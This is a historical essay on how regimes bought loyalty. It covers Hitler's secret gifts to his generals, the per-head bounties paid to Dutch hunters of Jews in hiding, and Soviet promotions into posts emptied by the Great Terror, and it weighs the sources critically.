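German rulers had long rewarded successful commanders in public. After Helmuth von Moltke defeated Austria in 1866, the North German parliament voted him 200,000 thalers to buy an estate. The reward was publicly tied to his victory and added to his reputation. Hitler generally kept his gifts confidential and gave them for birthdays and weddings instead of victories. Lammers told officers not to talk about the payments and to put as little as possible in writing.

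A secret payment could not improve a general's reputation, but it could damage it if it became known. Many of the generals came from old noble families and professed to despise the Nazis as upstarts. They also prided themselves on a Prussian tradition of modest service, so they had good reason to hide an income that would have shocked their own lieutenants. Secrecy also made it harder for officers to compare what they received or to treat a particular sum as the standard rate.

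After the war, Brauchitsch denied under oath at Nuremberg that he had taken any secret payments, although his bank records showed RM 4,000 a month from 1938 until the end of the war. Franz Halder, the former chief of the army general staff, also denied it but fell silent when an American prosecutor produced the records. Erhard Milch of the air force admitted the payments but said they made up for the salary he had lost by leaving Lufthansa. Goda (2000) calls this explanation "ridiculous" in *Black Marks*, the main scholarly article on the subject. The denials suggest that Brauchitsch and Halder knew the payments looked bad, though by then they also had good reason to play down their ties to Hitler.

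Hitler could stop the secret payments whenever he wished, and Lammers told the recipients so. A field marshal with RM 26,000 in salary and RM 48,000 in supplements would have lost almost two thirds of his income. The payments began as a reward, but the possibility of losing them soon worked as a threat too, just as an ambitious clerk who had been given a better post could be demoted from it.

Friedrich Paulus's case shows that the payments depended on loyalty to Hitler rather than military success. He lost an army at Stalingrad and surrendered in early 1943, yet the payments continued. According to Goda, they stopped because Paulus had gone on Soviet radio and blamed Hitler for the defeat.

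### Did the generals obey because of the money?

Most of these officers had obeyed Hitler before they received anything. By mid-1940, when the gifts became common, they had already planned and fought the campaigns in Poland and France, and many shared the regime's nationalism and hatred of communism. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that the payments were selective incentives and not bribes in the strict sense. A bribe induces someone to betray his employer, whereas Hitler was paying his own generals to do what they were already obliged to do.

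The gifts became larger and more frequent in 1942 and 1943, as the war went badly and loyalty became harder to take for granted. The timing suggests that Hitler was trying to keep officers whose loyalty might otherwise have weakened, though it doesn't show that he succeeded.

Officers known to be critical of Hitler's military leadership, such as Rundstedt, Wilhelm von Leeb and Admiral Erich Raeder, received more than convinced Nazis such as Walter Model, Karl Dönitz and Ferdinand Schörner. The payments may have been aimed at critics, since paying a believer would change nothing, but much of the difference may be due to age if the largest cheques came on sixtieth and sixty-fifth birthdays. Rundstedt, Leeb and Raeder all turned 65 in 1940 or 1941, while Model, Dönitz and Schörner were still in their early fifties at the end of the war.

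Leeb's case comes closest to an explicit bargain. In the summer of 1941, while commanding the northern army group in the invasion of the Soviet Union, he sent mildly critical reports about the massacres of Jews at Kaunas in Lithuania. Rudolf Schmundt, one of Hitler's military aides, told him that he was out of line and should cooperate with the SS. Schmundt also asked whether Leeb appreciated his monthly payments and mentioned that Hitler planned to give him RM 250,000 for his birthday in September. Leeb did not protest again and received the cheque. Goda treats him as typical of officers whose greed overcame whatever revulsion they felt.

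Greed may well have mattered, but Leeb's objections were weak from the start. He approved of killing the Jewish men and thought only that killing women and children might be going too far, so a reprimand alone might have been enough to silence him. Schmundt reprimanded him and reminded him of the money in the same exchange, so nobody can say which made him keep quiet.

Hitler rewarded the tank general Heinz Guderian with land. In early 1943 he let Guderian choose an estate in the conquered east, and Guderian made several trips to look for one. The SS also wanted some of the properties he liked. He settled on Deipenhof, and the noble family that owned it had to leave. The estate covered 937 hectares and was worth RM 1.24 million, nearly 48 times a field marshal's annual salary.

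Goda argues that the estate changed Guderian's conduct. Guderian had been expressing doubts about Hitler's military leadership since late 1941, but now he stopped. Though he was famously rude and outspoken, he asked the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, to talk Hitler out of the planned attack at Kursk. In his diary, Goebbels called him "a glowing and unqualified follower of the Führer". In January 1945 the estate fell behind Soviet lines, and Guderian began to quarrel openly with Hitler again.

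This is the sort of evidence needed for the withdrawal test, since Guderian's criticism stopped when he received the reward and resumed when he lost it. But other things changed at the same times. Hitler had dismissed him in December 1941 and recalled him in early 1943, so he had just regained his career when he was promised an estate. By January 1945 he was chief of the army general staff, and the offensive that overran his land had also shattered the front he was responsible for, so he would have had plenty to argue about even without an estate.

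The estate did not make Guderian wholly reliable either. He knew about the July 1944 plot against Hitler beforehand and neither joined it nor reported it. On the day of the attempt he was at Deipenhof, where the conspirators couldn't reach him. Once he knew that Hitler was alive, he ordered tank units in Berlin to stay loyal, and he later sat on the court that expelled the plotters from the army. His conduct was consistent with hedging until he knew who would win. The estate gave him more to lose, but a general without one might have done the same.

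Field Marshal Günther von Kluge accepted RM 250,000 from Hitler on his sixtieth birthday in October 1942, although he sensed what Hitler wanted. That figure comes from Ueberschär and Vogel. John Wheeler-Bennett, in an older account, gives twice as much and adds that Hitler offered to pay for improvements to Kluge's estate. Kluge nevertheless stayed in touch with the conspirators and did not report the plot. On 20 July 1944 he refused to act when he learned that Hitler had survived, and he killed himself the following month because of his involvement. The money may have made him more hesitant, but the failure of the bomb is a simpler explanation for his refusal.

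Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben is a clearer counterexample. He was on Lammers's list, but he had agreed to command the armed forces if the coup succeeded. After it failed, officials crossed out his name and ordered his family to repay some of the money. The demand shows that the regime expected loyalty in return for the payments, but Witzleben evidently did not see them that way or did not care.

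Historians can't compare the recipients with officers who refused, because no refusal is documented. Kurt Zeitzler, Halder's successor, reportedly turned down a gift, but he was drawing the monthly allowance in 1944. Goda reports that Erwin Rommel's family lost its payments after the plot, but Ueberschär and Vogel found no sign that Rommel had ever received any and could not tell whether he had declined them.

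The gifts also became routine. When Hitler removed Field Marshal Fedor von Bock from his command in December 1941, Bock's first reaction was to ask whether the payments would continue. Raeder wanted Hitler to cancel the tax on the interest his supplement earned, and Wolfram von Richthofen asked to receive a quarter of his in Italian lire because prices were rising in Italy. People feel less grateful for money they expect, although they may be just as afraid of losing it.

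The payments probably helped to keep some doubters quiet, plausibly including Leeb and Guderian. They do not seem to have made men obey who would otherwise have rebelled, and they failed with Witzleben, the recipient who most clearly had rebellion in mind.

### Seven and a half guilders a head

In March 1943 the German authorities in the Netherlands calculated that about 25,000 Jews had fled or gone into hiding. Hanns Rauter, the highest-ranking SS officer in the country, had cabled Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to propose paying bounties for their arrest. The Dutch journalist Ad van Liempt described the cable in an interview with Israel National News. His book *Kopgeld* ("Head money", 2002) is the main study of the people who collected the bounties.

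Wilhelm Harster, who commanded the German security police, set the reward for arresting Jews at 7.50 guilders per person. According to TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke*, he allowed double if the captive had broken another regulation. Policemen in Amsterdam's Bureau of Jewish Affairs and civilians working for the Central Office for Jewish Emigration, the German agency that organised the deportations, could claim the money. The reward was the same for a baby as for an adult, according to Joods Monument's *Kolonne Henneicke*. Informants received a modest fee.

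Bar Efrat, an Israeli researcher whose archival work the news agency JTA reported, found that the head money began at five guilders, rose to 7.50 and reached 40 towards the end of the war. The effect of these increases on arrests is hard to measure because those still in hiding became fewer and harder to find as the hunters caught more people. Arrests might therefore have fallen even if the higher payments made the hunters work harder.

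The most notorious hunters belonged to the Henneicke Column, led by Wim Henneicke, a 33-year-old former car mechanic with underworld contacts. It began as the detective branch of an office that inventoried the furniture of deported Jews, some of which ended up in the Hamburg auctions. The branch searched for valuables that Jews had left with friends and neighbours. So much went missing under the previous chief that the Germans replaced him with Henneicke, who had himself been dealing in property stolen from Jews.

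Van Liempt writes in the Nationaal Archief's *Op zoveel ellende was ik niet voorbereid* that the column had 30 men at first and later 50. *Betrayer's Bounty*, on tweedewereldoorlog.nl, counts 25 full-time employees and about as many helpers. It also describes one of the few surviving receipts, for five premiums of 7.50 guilders.

The column arrested between 8,000 and 9,000 people from March to the end of September 1943. Van Liempt's cautious estimate for all the specialised hunters, including the police, is about 15,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says*, the men earned a basic wage of about 15 guilders a week. A hunter's weekly pay in guilders was therefore

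$$W = 15 + 7.5n$$

where n is the number of people he caught. If fifty men shared 8,500 arrests equally, each made 170 in about 28 weeks, or roughly six a week. Six arrests brought 45 guilders in premiums, three times the basic wage, for a total of 60. The real distribution was surely less equal, since half the men were only helpers, but for an active hunter most of the official pay must have come from arrests. (JTA describes five guilders as a week's pay for an unskilled labourer, which is hard to reconcile with a basic wage of 15.)

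At 7.50 guilders each, 8,500 arrests cost the Germans only 63,750 guilders. The money probably came from the Jews themselves. Since 1941 the Germans had forced them to hand over their assets to Lippmann, Rosenthal & Co., a bank in Amsterdam, and the office that employed the hunters was part of the same system of plunder. This is an inference from how the system worked, and tracing the payments would provide better evidence.

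The hunters posed as friends or relatives of Jews in hiding and used papers taken from one captive to find the next. They knocked out one man's teeth to make him say where his children were. They travelled for days to catch a three-year-old girl, Floortje Citroen, whom the Germans later murdered at Sobibor. A premium worth a few hours' pay would hardly have covered such a journey, which suggests that it was not the only motive, although the hunters may have made other arrests on the way.

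The hunters also stole from the people they arrested. A family in hiding often carried its remaining money and jewellery, which could easily be worth more than several premiums. Someone in hiding might have hoped to bribe a hunter with more than the 7.50-guilder premium, but the hunter could take the money and still make the arrest.

### Unemployment, party membership and hatred

Nearly all the men in Henneicke's branch were recruited from the files of the regional employment office, and many had been living on unemployment benefit. They also had to belong to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. A steady wage gave unemployed men a good reason to take the job, but because the recruiters chose men who were both out of work and party members, we cannot tell from this group alone whether unemployment or party membership mattered more. It would help to compare them with unemployed NSB members who turned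 down the work.

The earliest recruits signed up to look for furniture and silver before the premium existed, so it can't explain why they joined, but it can help explain why they turned to arresting Jews. According to TracesOfWar, the inventories became less important to the men once they had premiums in mind. But their superiors also wanted Jews arrested, so the men's orders changed at the same time as their pay.

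The special police units offer a rough comparison. Van Liempt's estimates imply that their 300 or so men across the country made between 6,000 and 9,000 arrests, or 20 to 30 each, compared with about 170 for each member of the column. The premium may partly explain the difference, but Amsterdam's police could claim it too. The column also worked in the city with by far the most Jews, while the police units had to hunt the resistance as well. Even so, a sixfold difference is large enough to make it plausible that paying for each arrest led to more arrests.

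Almost all the policemen in these units were NSB members as well, and their superiors picked the most motivated. One man withdrew, saying "This is no work for me", and was not punished. His case does not prove that everyone could have refused, but fear is a poor explanation for people who volunteered. Van Liempt attributes the civilians' conduct to greed and hatred of Jews and says they knew their victims would probably be killed. The cruelty of the arrests is stronger evidence of hatred than the NSB requirement, since people could join the Dutch party for a job, just as Germans could join the Nazi Party for one.

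Much of what historians know about the hunters comes from the files of their postwar trials, where defendants facing execution had reason to claim that they acted out of poverty rather than ideological conviction. Researchers gained access to the column's files around the turn of the century, and access to the Dutch collaboration archive as a whole widened in January 2025. The wider access should make it easier to compare the hunters with NSB members who did other work. Prewar employment records would be especially valuable because they were not written to influence a court.

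### Gifts and piece rates

The hunters received a fixed sum for each Jew they arrested, while Hitler's generals received gifts with no specified duties attached. This difference affected what each kind of payment could achieve.

A piece rate works only if the employer can count the results, and the Germans could count the prisoners that hunters delivered to the Hollandsche Schouwburg, a theatre in Amsterdam. Every arrest paid the same, so a hunter always had a reason to make another. Once paid, he owed the Germans nothing, and he did not have to like them or feel grateful to them.

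Hitler could not have paid his generals by results, as head money did for arrests, because he wanted them not to criticise him or conspire against him, and such restraint cannot be counted. A general paid per battle would also have known exactly what he owed, and could have considered the debt settled once he had fought. When he received an unexplained cheque on his birthday, he had to work out for himself what might displease Hitler, and the obligation had no obvious end. The supplements continued even after an officer retired, which makes much more sense as payment for silence than as payment for commanding troops.

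Hitler's gifts gave generals no particular reason to make an extra effort, because a field marshal got the same RM 4,000 a month whether he fought well or badly. He could also accept the money and interpret his obligation very loosely, as Witzleben did. Hunters paid for each Jew they caught had less freedom to do this, because one who caught nobody earned no premium.

In the last months of the war, Erich von Manstein and three other field marshals kept changing the bank accounts into which Lammers paid their supplements. They wanted to keep the money out of reach of the advancing Allies and evidently hoped to still have it after the regime fell. Most of the officers' estates lay in the east and were lost, but Leeb's family still owned its Bavarian forest around 2000, when it was worth 2.2 million Deutschmarks.

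The premiums were too small to give a hunter much of a stake in the regime, but he had good reason to fear punishment for what he did to earn them. The Dutch resistance killed Henneicke in December 1944. Willem Briedé, who led the column with him and headed its parent office, escaped to Germany, where he died in 1962 with a Dutch death sentence against him. Most of the other hunters stood trial in the late 1940s. Firing squads executed at least two, but the authorities commuted almost all the death sentences to life imprisonment, and most of the convicted men were free by 1960.

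## Promotion into the posts of the purged in the Soviet Union

Hitler gave his generals money and land. In Stalin's Soviet Union the most valuable reward was usually a post, which brought authority and, at the higher levels, goods that ordinary people couldn't buy. During the Great Terror, NKVD arrests left a huge number of posts vacant. In 1979 the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*, complained that scholars had always concentrated on the purge's victims and neglected its beneficiaries. She found that many beneficiaries were former workers and young Communists whom Stalin had sent to engineering school a few years earlier. It is harder to tell whether Stalin had people arrested to make room for them, and whether the hope of a post led anyone to help the NKVD.

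### Workers at engineering school

When the Soviet Union began its First Five-Year Plan in 1928, only 138 Communist engineers worked in its industrial enterprises. In 1927, 8,396 party members, fewer than 1 percent, had completed higher education, and most of them had not studied a technical subject. Many factories had a Communist director, often a former worker with little schooling, and engineers who did not belong to the party. The engineers made the decisions, and the director signed the papers and attended meetings.

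Stalin attacked this arrangement in 1928, when mining engineers from Shakhty, in the Donbass coalfield, went on trial for sabotage. He argued that they had got away with it because their Communist bosses did not understand the work. His remedy was to turn workers and Communists into engineers. Alexei Rykov, who headed the government, objected that industry could not replace the existing experts and should stop harassing them, but he lost the argument.

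The party picked almost 10,000 Communists for engineering schools and other colleges between 1928 and 1931, and the trade unions picked nearly as many workers. Far more enrolled without being picked. Fitzpatrick estimates that about 150,000 Communists and workers had entered higher education in this way by the beginning of 1933. They belonged to a larger group known as promoted workers (*vydvizhentsy*), which also included people promoted directly from the factory floor into responsible jobs. There were 140,638 such promotions between 1928 and 1933.

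Studying was a sacrifice at first, though students could expect a better job later. They lived on a small stipend in overcrowded dormitories, often away from their families, and many struggled with the coursework. But from the winter of 1929–30, when enrolment surged, a young Communist who stayed at work might have to go to the countryside to force peasants into collective farms, or to a distant building site such as the new steel town of Magnitogorsk. Some students therefore probably enrolled to avoid these harsher assignments as well as to get a better job.

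They can't have enrolled to get the posts that the Terror later opened, because nobody in 1930 could have known there would be so many. The general prospect of promotion may have drawn them to college, but they couldn't have expected to rise so quickly.

### From graduation to high office

Alexei Kosygin, the son of a St Petersburg worker, was about 26 when he entered the Leningrad Textile Institute in 1930. He had fought in the Civil War, worked for consumer cooperatives in Siberia and joined the party in 1927. He graduated in 1935, was running a large textile plant by 1937, and in 1939 became people's commissar, or minister, for the Soviet textile industry. He headed the Soviet government from 1964.

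Leonid Brezhnev was born in 1906 to a factory worker's family in Ukraine and became a land surveyor. In 1930 he dropped out of an agricultural academy in Moscow, went home, took a job in a metallurgical plant and enrolled at the local metallurgical institute. He graduated in 1935. After a short time as an engineer and a year in the army, he became deputy chairman of the town council in 1937 and a secretary of the regional party committee in 1939. He led the Soviet Union from 1964 until his death in 1982.

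Brezhnev had risen to deputy head of the agriculture department for the Urals before he studied metallurgy, so at least part of his success was a selection effect. Fitzpatrick says the men whose careers she traces were the best of the group and tended to have had more schooling than the rest.

In March 1938 the party's Central Committee and the government for the first time decided themselves where the latest graduates should work. They appointed more than 2,000 of the class of 12,520 directly to very responsible positions. Of these, 482 became directors or chief engineers of industrial enterprises, or their deputies.

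Fitzpatrick also counted how many of the country's leaders had entered higher education as adults during the First Five-Year Plan.

| Leading body | Share from this group |
|---|---|
| Central Committee, 1939 (full and candidate members) | at least 14% (20 of 138) |
| Central Committee, 1952 (full members) | 36% |
| Ministers and deputy ministers, 1952 | 50% |
| Politburo, the party's top committee, 1979 (full members) | 50% |

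The 1952 figures leave out people whose education is unknown. The group held only one in seven Central Committee seats right after the Terror, so much of its later dominance came from promotions in the following decades. Some of these promotions would have happened anyway, as older officials retired or died. But Fitzpatrick points out that the promoted workers were on average only about ten years younger than the officials above them, so without the purge they would probably have waited many years to reach the top.

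Most of them also seem to have survived. In January 1941 government statisticians surveyed the country's "leading cadres and specialists". The survey included 152,000 of the roughly 170,000 people who had graduated between 1928 and 1932. Fitzpatrick concludes that 89 percent of the 1928–1932 graduates held leading posts, as did 72 percent of those who graduated between 1933 and 1937.

The 89 percent figure is better evidence that graduates survived than that they were promoted. If the figures are right, the Terror permanently removed at most about 18,000 of the earlier graduates, and probably fewer, because the survey left out those working in the army, the security services and the party's own staff. But a survey of "specialists" may have included engineers with ordinary jobs. The figures also cover graduates of all social backgrounds and leave out everyone who did not finish the course.

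People who had gone straight from the factory floor into management often did worse. Feldman (2020), in *Cadres Promotions in 1917–1941*, reports that the first five-year plans raised 800,000 to 900,000 people to higher positions, but the drop-out among the new managers was "monstrous". He argues that large-scale promotion was limited to the first plan, and that for the sake of industrialization the regime sacrificed many of the people it promoted. His account is compatible with Fitzpatrick's if the graduates of the 1930s often replaced workers promoted earlier who had failed or fallen from favour.

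### How one arrest produces several promotions

Suppose the NKVD arrests the director of a factory. The chief engineer becomes director, the head of a workshop becomes chief engineer, an ordinary engineer takes over the workshop, and a new graduate gets the engineer's job. One arrest has advanced four people through what sociologists call a vacancy chain.

The arrest of a workshop head would move up only two people, the engineer and the graduate. In general, if the graduate starts at level 0 and the director is at level 4, the number of steps that people climb is

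$$S = k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n$$

where each *k* is the level of a post that an arrest has emptied. The arrests of one director, one chief engineer and two workshop heads would produce 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 steps. The formula assumes that somebody refills every post and that all the newcomers enter at the bottom.

A vacancy for a factory director could move four people up one step each or one person up four steps. When the Central Committee made a new graduate a factory director in 1938, the graduate rose four steps, while the chief engineer, the workshop head and the engineer stayed where they were. The Soviet leadership made enough such appointments to produce some spectacular careers, but each one must have disappointed several people who had expected promotion.

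### The purge of the Red Army

Historians can see who lost and who could gain in the army's high command because they know the ranks and fates of most of its officers. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin 2025) collects biographies of the 1,863 officers who held a general's rank in 1936. It reports that the NKVD arrested almost two thirds of them within two years and that almost half were executed. Its detailed count is at least 780 executions, or about 42 percent, which is consistent with "almost half" if one leaves out the 127 officers whose fate is unknown and includes some 30 who died in custody or killed themselves during arrest.

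The table below uses their figures for the 1,844 officers who were still alive when the main wave of arrests began in May 1937. "Removed" means executed, sent to a labour camp or dead before trial. The promotions column is hypothetical and assumes that the army filled every gap from the rank directly below.

| Rank in 1936 | Officers | Removed | Promoted to fill gaps above | Left in the same rank |
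|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps commander or higher | 153 | 131 | – | 22 |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 131 | 50 |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 405 | 265 |
| Colonels and others below | – | – | 971 | – |

Filling the 131 vacancies at the top takes 131 division commanders. Another 274 division commanders had been removed, so 405 brigade commanders are promoted to replace them all. Colonels then fill the 971 vacancies among brigade commanders. Removing 971 officers therefore leads to 1,507 promotions, not counting those needed to replace the colonels.

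Division commanders had more to fear than to gain from the purge. They had a 29 percent chance of promotion and a 60 percent chance of being executed, sent to a camp or dying in custody. Lower-ranking officers had much better odds. In the Pacific Fleet, according to a count that Zakharov and Sonin cite, the NKVD arrested 29 of the 34 most senior officers but only 99 of the 879 captain-lieutenants, or 11 percent. The captain-lieutenants stood three ranks below the most junior of those 34, and most of the vacancies were above them.

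An officer's risk of arrest varied with his ethnicity and past service. Zakharov and Sonin found that, with other characteristics held at their average, 90 percent of ethnic Latvians would have been removed, compared with 53 percent of Russians. Officers who had visited Germany on official exchanges before 1934 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be victims than comparable officers who hadn't. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, whose old commander was loyal to Stalin and whose former comrades included the defence commissar, were about 12 points less likely to be victims.

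Among officers of the same rank, younger men were more likely to be removed. In the model, a 40-year-old had a 66 percent chance of removal and a 60-year-old a 38 percent chance. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin targeted the most competent officers, reasoning that men who reach a high rank early have usually been promoted on merit. That is plausible, but a young general may also have risen through a powerful patron, and Zakharov and Sonin mention that rulers may fear younger men because they take more risks.

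After the German invasion of June 1941, youth became an advantage. About a third of the 1,107 men who were already generals were promoted again during the war, and each additional year of age lowered a general's chance by 1.8 percentage points. Zakharov and Sonin infer that the purge had removed the kind of officer the army turned out to need, and that this contributed to the disasters of 1941–42. They describe these as promotions of 1941–42, but their data run to May 1945 and don't separate the first year from the rest. Armies at war may also prefer younger commanders because the work is exhausting.

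Many of the generals of 1941 owed their promotion partly to the purge. They had gained a great deal from it, but the vacancies also put inexperienced men in charge of large forces. Rewarding people with posts, unlike giving them paintings or cheques, makes a regime depend on how well they do the job.

### Was making room the aim?

Fitzpatrick's best evidence that Stalin cared about the replacements comes from what Stalin and his closest associate, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the Central Committee in early 1937. A court had just convicted Georgy Piatakov, the deputy head of heavy industry, of sabotage. Stalin and Molotov compared his trial with that of the Shakhty engineers in 1928. They said the supposed wreckers in the earlier case had been experts from outside the party, while those of 1937 were Communists who lacked expertise. Molotov said the country now had tens of thousands of loyal Communists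 with proper technical training and so could do without people like Piatakov.

The arrests also fell heavily on organisations that could employ these engineers. According to R. W. Davies's review in the London Review of Books, Fitzpatrick compared Moscow and Leningrad telephone directories from before and after the purge. About 60 percent of senior officials in heavy industry disappeared from them between 1937 and 1939, compared with 17 percent of writers, artists and other creative intellectuals. Some of those missing may just have moved, but it is hard to see why officials would have moved so much more often than writers.

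Fitzpatrick suggests that Stalin may have foreseen a large turnover of officials as one possibility, but she does not believe he was carrying out a master plan from 1928. She also suggests that the new graduates made a mass purge much more practical than it would have been five years earlier. Shatz's (1984) essay on how historians had explained the period, *Stalin, the Great Purge, and Russian History*, leaves open whether the new elite was the purpose of the purge or its existence gave Stalin an opportunity. Shatz also cites J. Arch Getty's view that the link was a coincidence, because the new men would have risen eventually and the purge, which had other causes, only sped up their rise.

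The case for a deliberate plan to create vacancies is weak. Such a plan could explain why Stalin removed officials but not why he had them shot, since he could have given their jobs to others without killing them. When Sergo Ordzhonikidze took over industry in 1930, for example, he moved many of the old directors to minor posts and appointed new ones.

Most of the victims had no post worth taking. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, puts the number of arrests between October 1936 and November 1938 at 1.7 million, of which 740,000 led to death sentences. The purge began with former oppositionists and senior officials, but in July 1937 Moscow ordered a much larger operation against "anti-Soviet elements", with quotas for arrests and executions in each region. The main targets were "kulaks", peasants whom the regime had classed as rich and dispossessed years before. Their arrests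 opened no posts for others, though they may have helped the NKVD men who made them win promotion.

The choice of victims in high posts doesn't suggest a careful plan to replace the unqualified either. Several Donbass industrial managers hurried to finish their engineering degrees in mid-1937 and announced it in the press, but they were purged anyway. For much of that year the newspapers called for the promotion of record-breaking workers, not graduates. They began to emphasise qualifications only in early 1938, when many posts were already empty. In the army, young and probably capable officers were in the most danger, the opposite of what one would expect if Stalin had wanted to replace old men with young ones.

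Zakharov and Sonin tested another possible motive, the fear of a military coup. In their model, twelve generals form a circle, each linked to his four nearest neighbours, and a dictator can arrest four of them. If the dictator knows that one general is plotting, he should arrest that general and those close to him. If he knows nothing, he should arrest every third general, so that any plotter will struggle to gather support. In June 1937 a secret court had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders shot for an alleged plot. If Stalin had been acting on real information about it, their subordinates should have been in unusual danger.

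Their risk of arrest was slightly higher in the spring of 1937, but not otherwise. Across the whole high command, an officer's fate had almost no correlation with that of his direct superiors and subordinates (0.043 or less). Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive. But Stalin could also have spread arrests evenly because he wanted vacancies in every part of the army, so the test is better evidence against a hunt for known plotters than for any other motive. Together with the evidence on age, though, it makes fear of the officers a more likely motive than a wish to promote their successors.

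The view that the graduates gave Stalin an opportunity therefore seems the most convincing, at least for industry. He could do without experienced managers because he had graduates to replace them. But even this view may give the graduates too much importance, since he purged the army just as savagely without a comparable supply of trained replacements.

### Did people denounce others for their jobs?

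In theory, an official could have got his superior's post by reporting him to the NKVD. A review of Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism* on the history website Not Even Past describes people who denounced others to protect themselves and to get rid of personal enemies. In early 1936, workers who wanted to break production records clashed with managers who obstructed them, and the authorities sacked several factory and mine directors and arrested some for sabotage. The press and local party organisations had instructions to side with the workers, so an ambitious worker could see that complaints against managers got results.

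Voluntary denunciation during the Terror was probably less common than people later imagined. According to Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, NKVD chief Nikolai Yezhov wanted to show Stalin that the whole people was helping to destroy the enemy, so he demanded regular reports on how many enemies had been caught on the initiative of ordinary citizens. The numbers were so low compared with total arrests that he soon stopped asking for them.

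Most names came from other sources. The NKVD already had files on former kulaks and oppositionists, and its interrogators beat more names out of prisoners. Scherbakova writes that when people blamed an arrest on a false denunciation, a prisoner had usually given the name under torture. The leadership encouraged the misunderstanding because it shifted the blame onto the public. At the 1939 party congress, speakers complained about false informers, including one man who had supposedly written 112 denunciations.

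Yezhov's abandoned statistics are good evidence that the share of arrests that began with a voluntary denunciation was low, because he had every reason to want a high number. But with 1.7 million arrests, even a 2 percent share would be 34,000 cases. Scherbakova also noted that the files on informers remained closed to historians, so neither the number of denunciations nor the mix of motives is known precisely. She thinks fear was the most important motive. From 1927 people could be punished for failing to report a political crime, and almost everyone had something to hide, such as a relative abroad or a father who had owned a shop.

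According to Scherbakova, informers received no material reward, and people who denounced a neighbour to get his room were disappointed. Between August 1937 and February 1938 the authorities confiscated 7,517 rooms in Moscow and gave 4,327 of them to the NKVD. That left 3,190 rooms for other people, so a few denouncers may have got the room they wanted. Those who did not may still have acted for gain.

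A post was an even less certain reward, because superiors often filled it from outside. In 1938 the Central Committee made Alexei Chuianov, a 33-year-old refrigeration engineer on its staff, the party chief of Stalingrad. A party secretary gave him a new suit, and he left the same day for a city he had never seen. Any local official who had helped bring down the previous chief in the hope of succeeding him had taken that risk without getting the post.

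That risk was considerable. Scherbakova reports that many informers, willing and unwilling, were themselves arrested in 1937. Suppose an official valued his superior's post at 20 and had a one-in-five chance of getting it by informing. His expected gain would be 4. If he counted his own arrest as a loss of 100, and informing raised his chance of arrest by only 5 percentage points, his expected loss would be 5. He would do better to keep quiet, unless he believed silence was even more dangerous.

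Davies accepts the finding of the historians Lynn Viola and Roberta Manning that old grudges in the countryside helped decide who became a victim. But in Belyi, the rural district that Manning studied, 30 of the 37 expulsions from the party in 1937 came after Moscow's order of 30 July. Grudges seem to have influenced the choice of victims much more than their number, and the same was probably true of ambition. Zakharov and Sonin consider the influence of fellow officers on arrests in the army minor compared with that of Stalin and the NKVD.

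### The dangers of a new post

Most people who moved into a purged official's job had therefore probably done nothing to cause the arrest. In return, the regime got their later service. Shatz argues that the new elite gave Stalin a firm base of support, and that its members were on the whole neither cynical careerists nor faceless bureaucrats. They came from worker and peasant families, admired Stalin as a practical man who got things done, and saw industrialization as progress for the country and for themselves. In his view, the party's programme satisfied both their ideals and their ambitions.

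If Shatz is right, belief and reward are hard to separate in these careers. The new men had little in common with the better educated, often middle-class officials they replaced, which made it easier to believe that those officials were traitors. Their promotion gave them another reason to believe it, since otherwise they owed their posts to the murder of innocent people. Shatz relies heavily on memoirs, especially those of Nikita Khrushchev, a former metalworker who succeeded Stalin as party leader. Memoirs are good evidence of how such men wanted to see themselves, but they badly underrepresent men who were promoted and then silenced in the camps.

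The newcomers also knew what had happened to their predecessors, and some were purged in turn. Khrushchev attributed his survival partly to his friendship with Stalin's wife, a fellow student at his industrial academy in Moscow. He called this friendship his "lucky lottery ticket". He also made it a rule not to ask about anything he hadn't been told. General Alexander Gorbatov, a poor peasant's son who had risen through the army, was arrested in 1938 and sent to forced labour in Kolyma, in the far north-east. The army took him back shortly before the war, and he later helped command the forces that captured Berlin.

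Shatz explains Gorbatov's return to service partly by a peasant's readiness to accept whatever life brings. Fear of going back to Kolyma would explain it at least as well. He could not safely have refused a command, so his faithful service is weak evidence of whether he valued the promotion.

Fear did not make every newcomer passive. Nikolai Patolichev graduated in 1937 and went to Yaroslavl the following year as the Central Committee's representative at a rubber works that repeated purges had thrown into chaos. He protested against further arrests there, and in 1939, aged 30, he became the region's party chief. The same protest might have got him killed a year earlier, but he made it just as Moscow was preparing to end the Terror.

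The promoted workers had good reason to want the Soviet system to last, since their posts existed only within it. But this did not tie them to Stalin personally after his death. In a secret speech to the party congress in 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin and condemned the purge that had helped men like himself to rise. He took care not to question the system that kept them in office. Shatz points out that he dated Stalin's crimes from 1934 and left the one-party state and the earlier industrialization programme largely uncriticised.

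## Goods and privileges reserved for Soviet officials

The people who took over purged officials' posts got more than a salary. A senior Soviet post came with better food, often a flat and a car, and, in the last years of Stalin's rule, a monthly envelope of untaxed cash. Officials who lost their posts also lost most of these benefits, which in theory gave the party a very strong hold over them. How well this worked is less clear, since officials with such benefits did little to save the Soviet state when it collapsed.

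### The lists of posts

Party committees at every level kept lists of posts that nobody could fill without their approval. The term "nomenklatura" referred to these lists and, by extension, to the people who held the posts. Lewin (2003) notes in *Rebuilding the Soviet Nomenklatura 1945-1948* that scholars have used the word both for the party's staffing procedures and for the group of officials those procedures produced.

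The party committee that approved an appointment also had to approve a dismissal. Krupyna (2024), in *Financial Privileges of the Nomenklatura of the Ukrainian SSR in the 1945-1950s*, gives head teachers, chief doctors and shop managers as examples. The education authorities formally appointed a head teacher after the party committee had chosen the candidate, and a head teacher who wanted to stay in the post had to keep the committee happy.

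The Central Committee's own list grew fastest in 1939–41, just after the Great Terror, when it came to include almost every important post in the country. According to *The Nomenclature Policy of the Central Committee of the All-Union Communist Party*, the list shrank sharply during the war, partly because the Germans had occupied so much territory.

### Bread, boots and caviar

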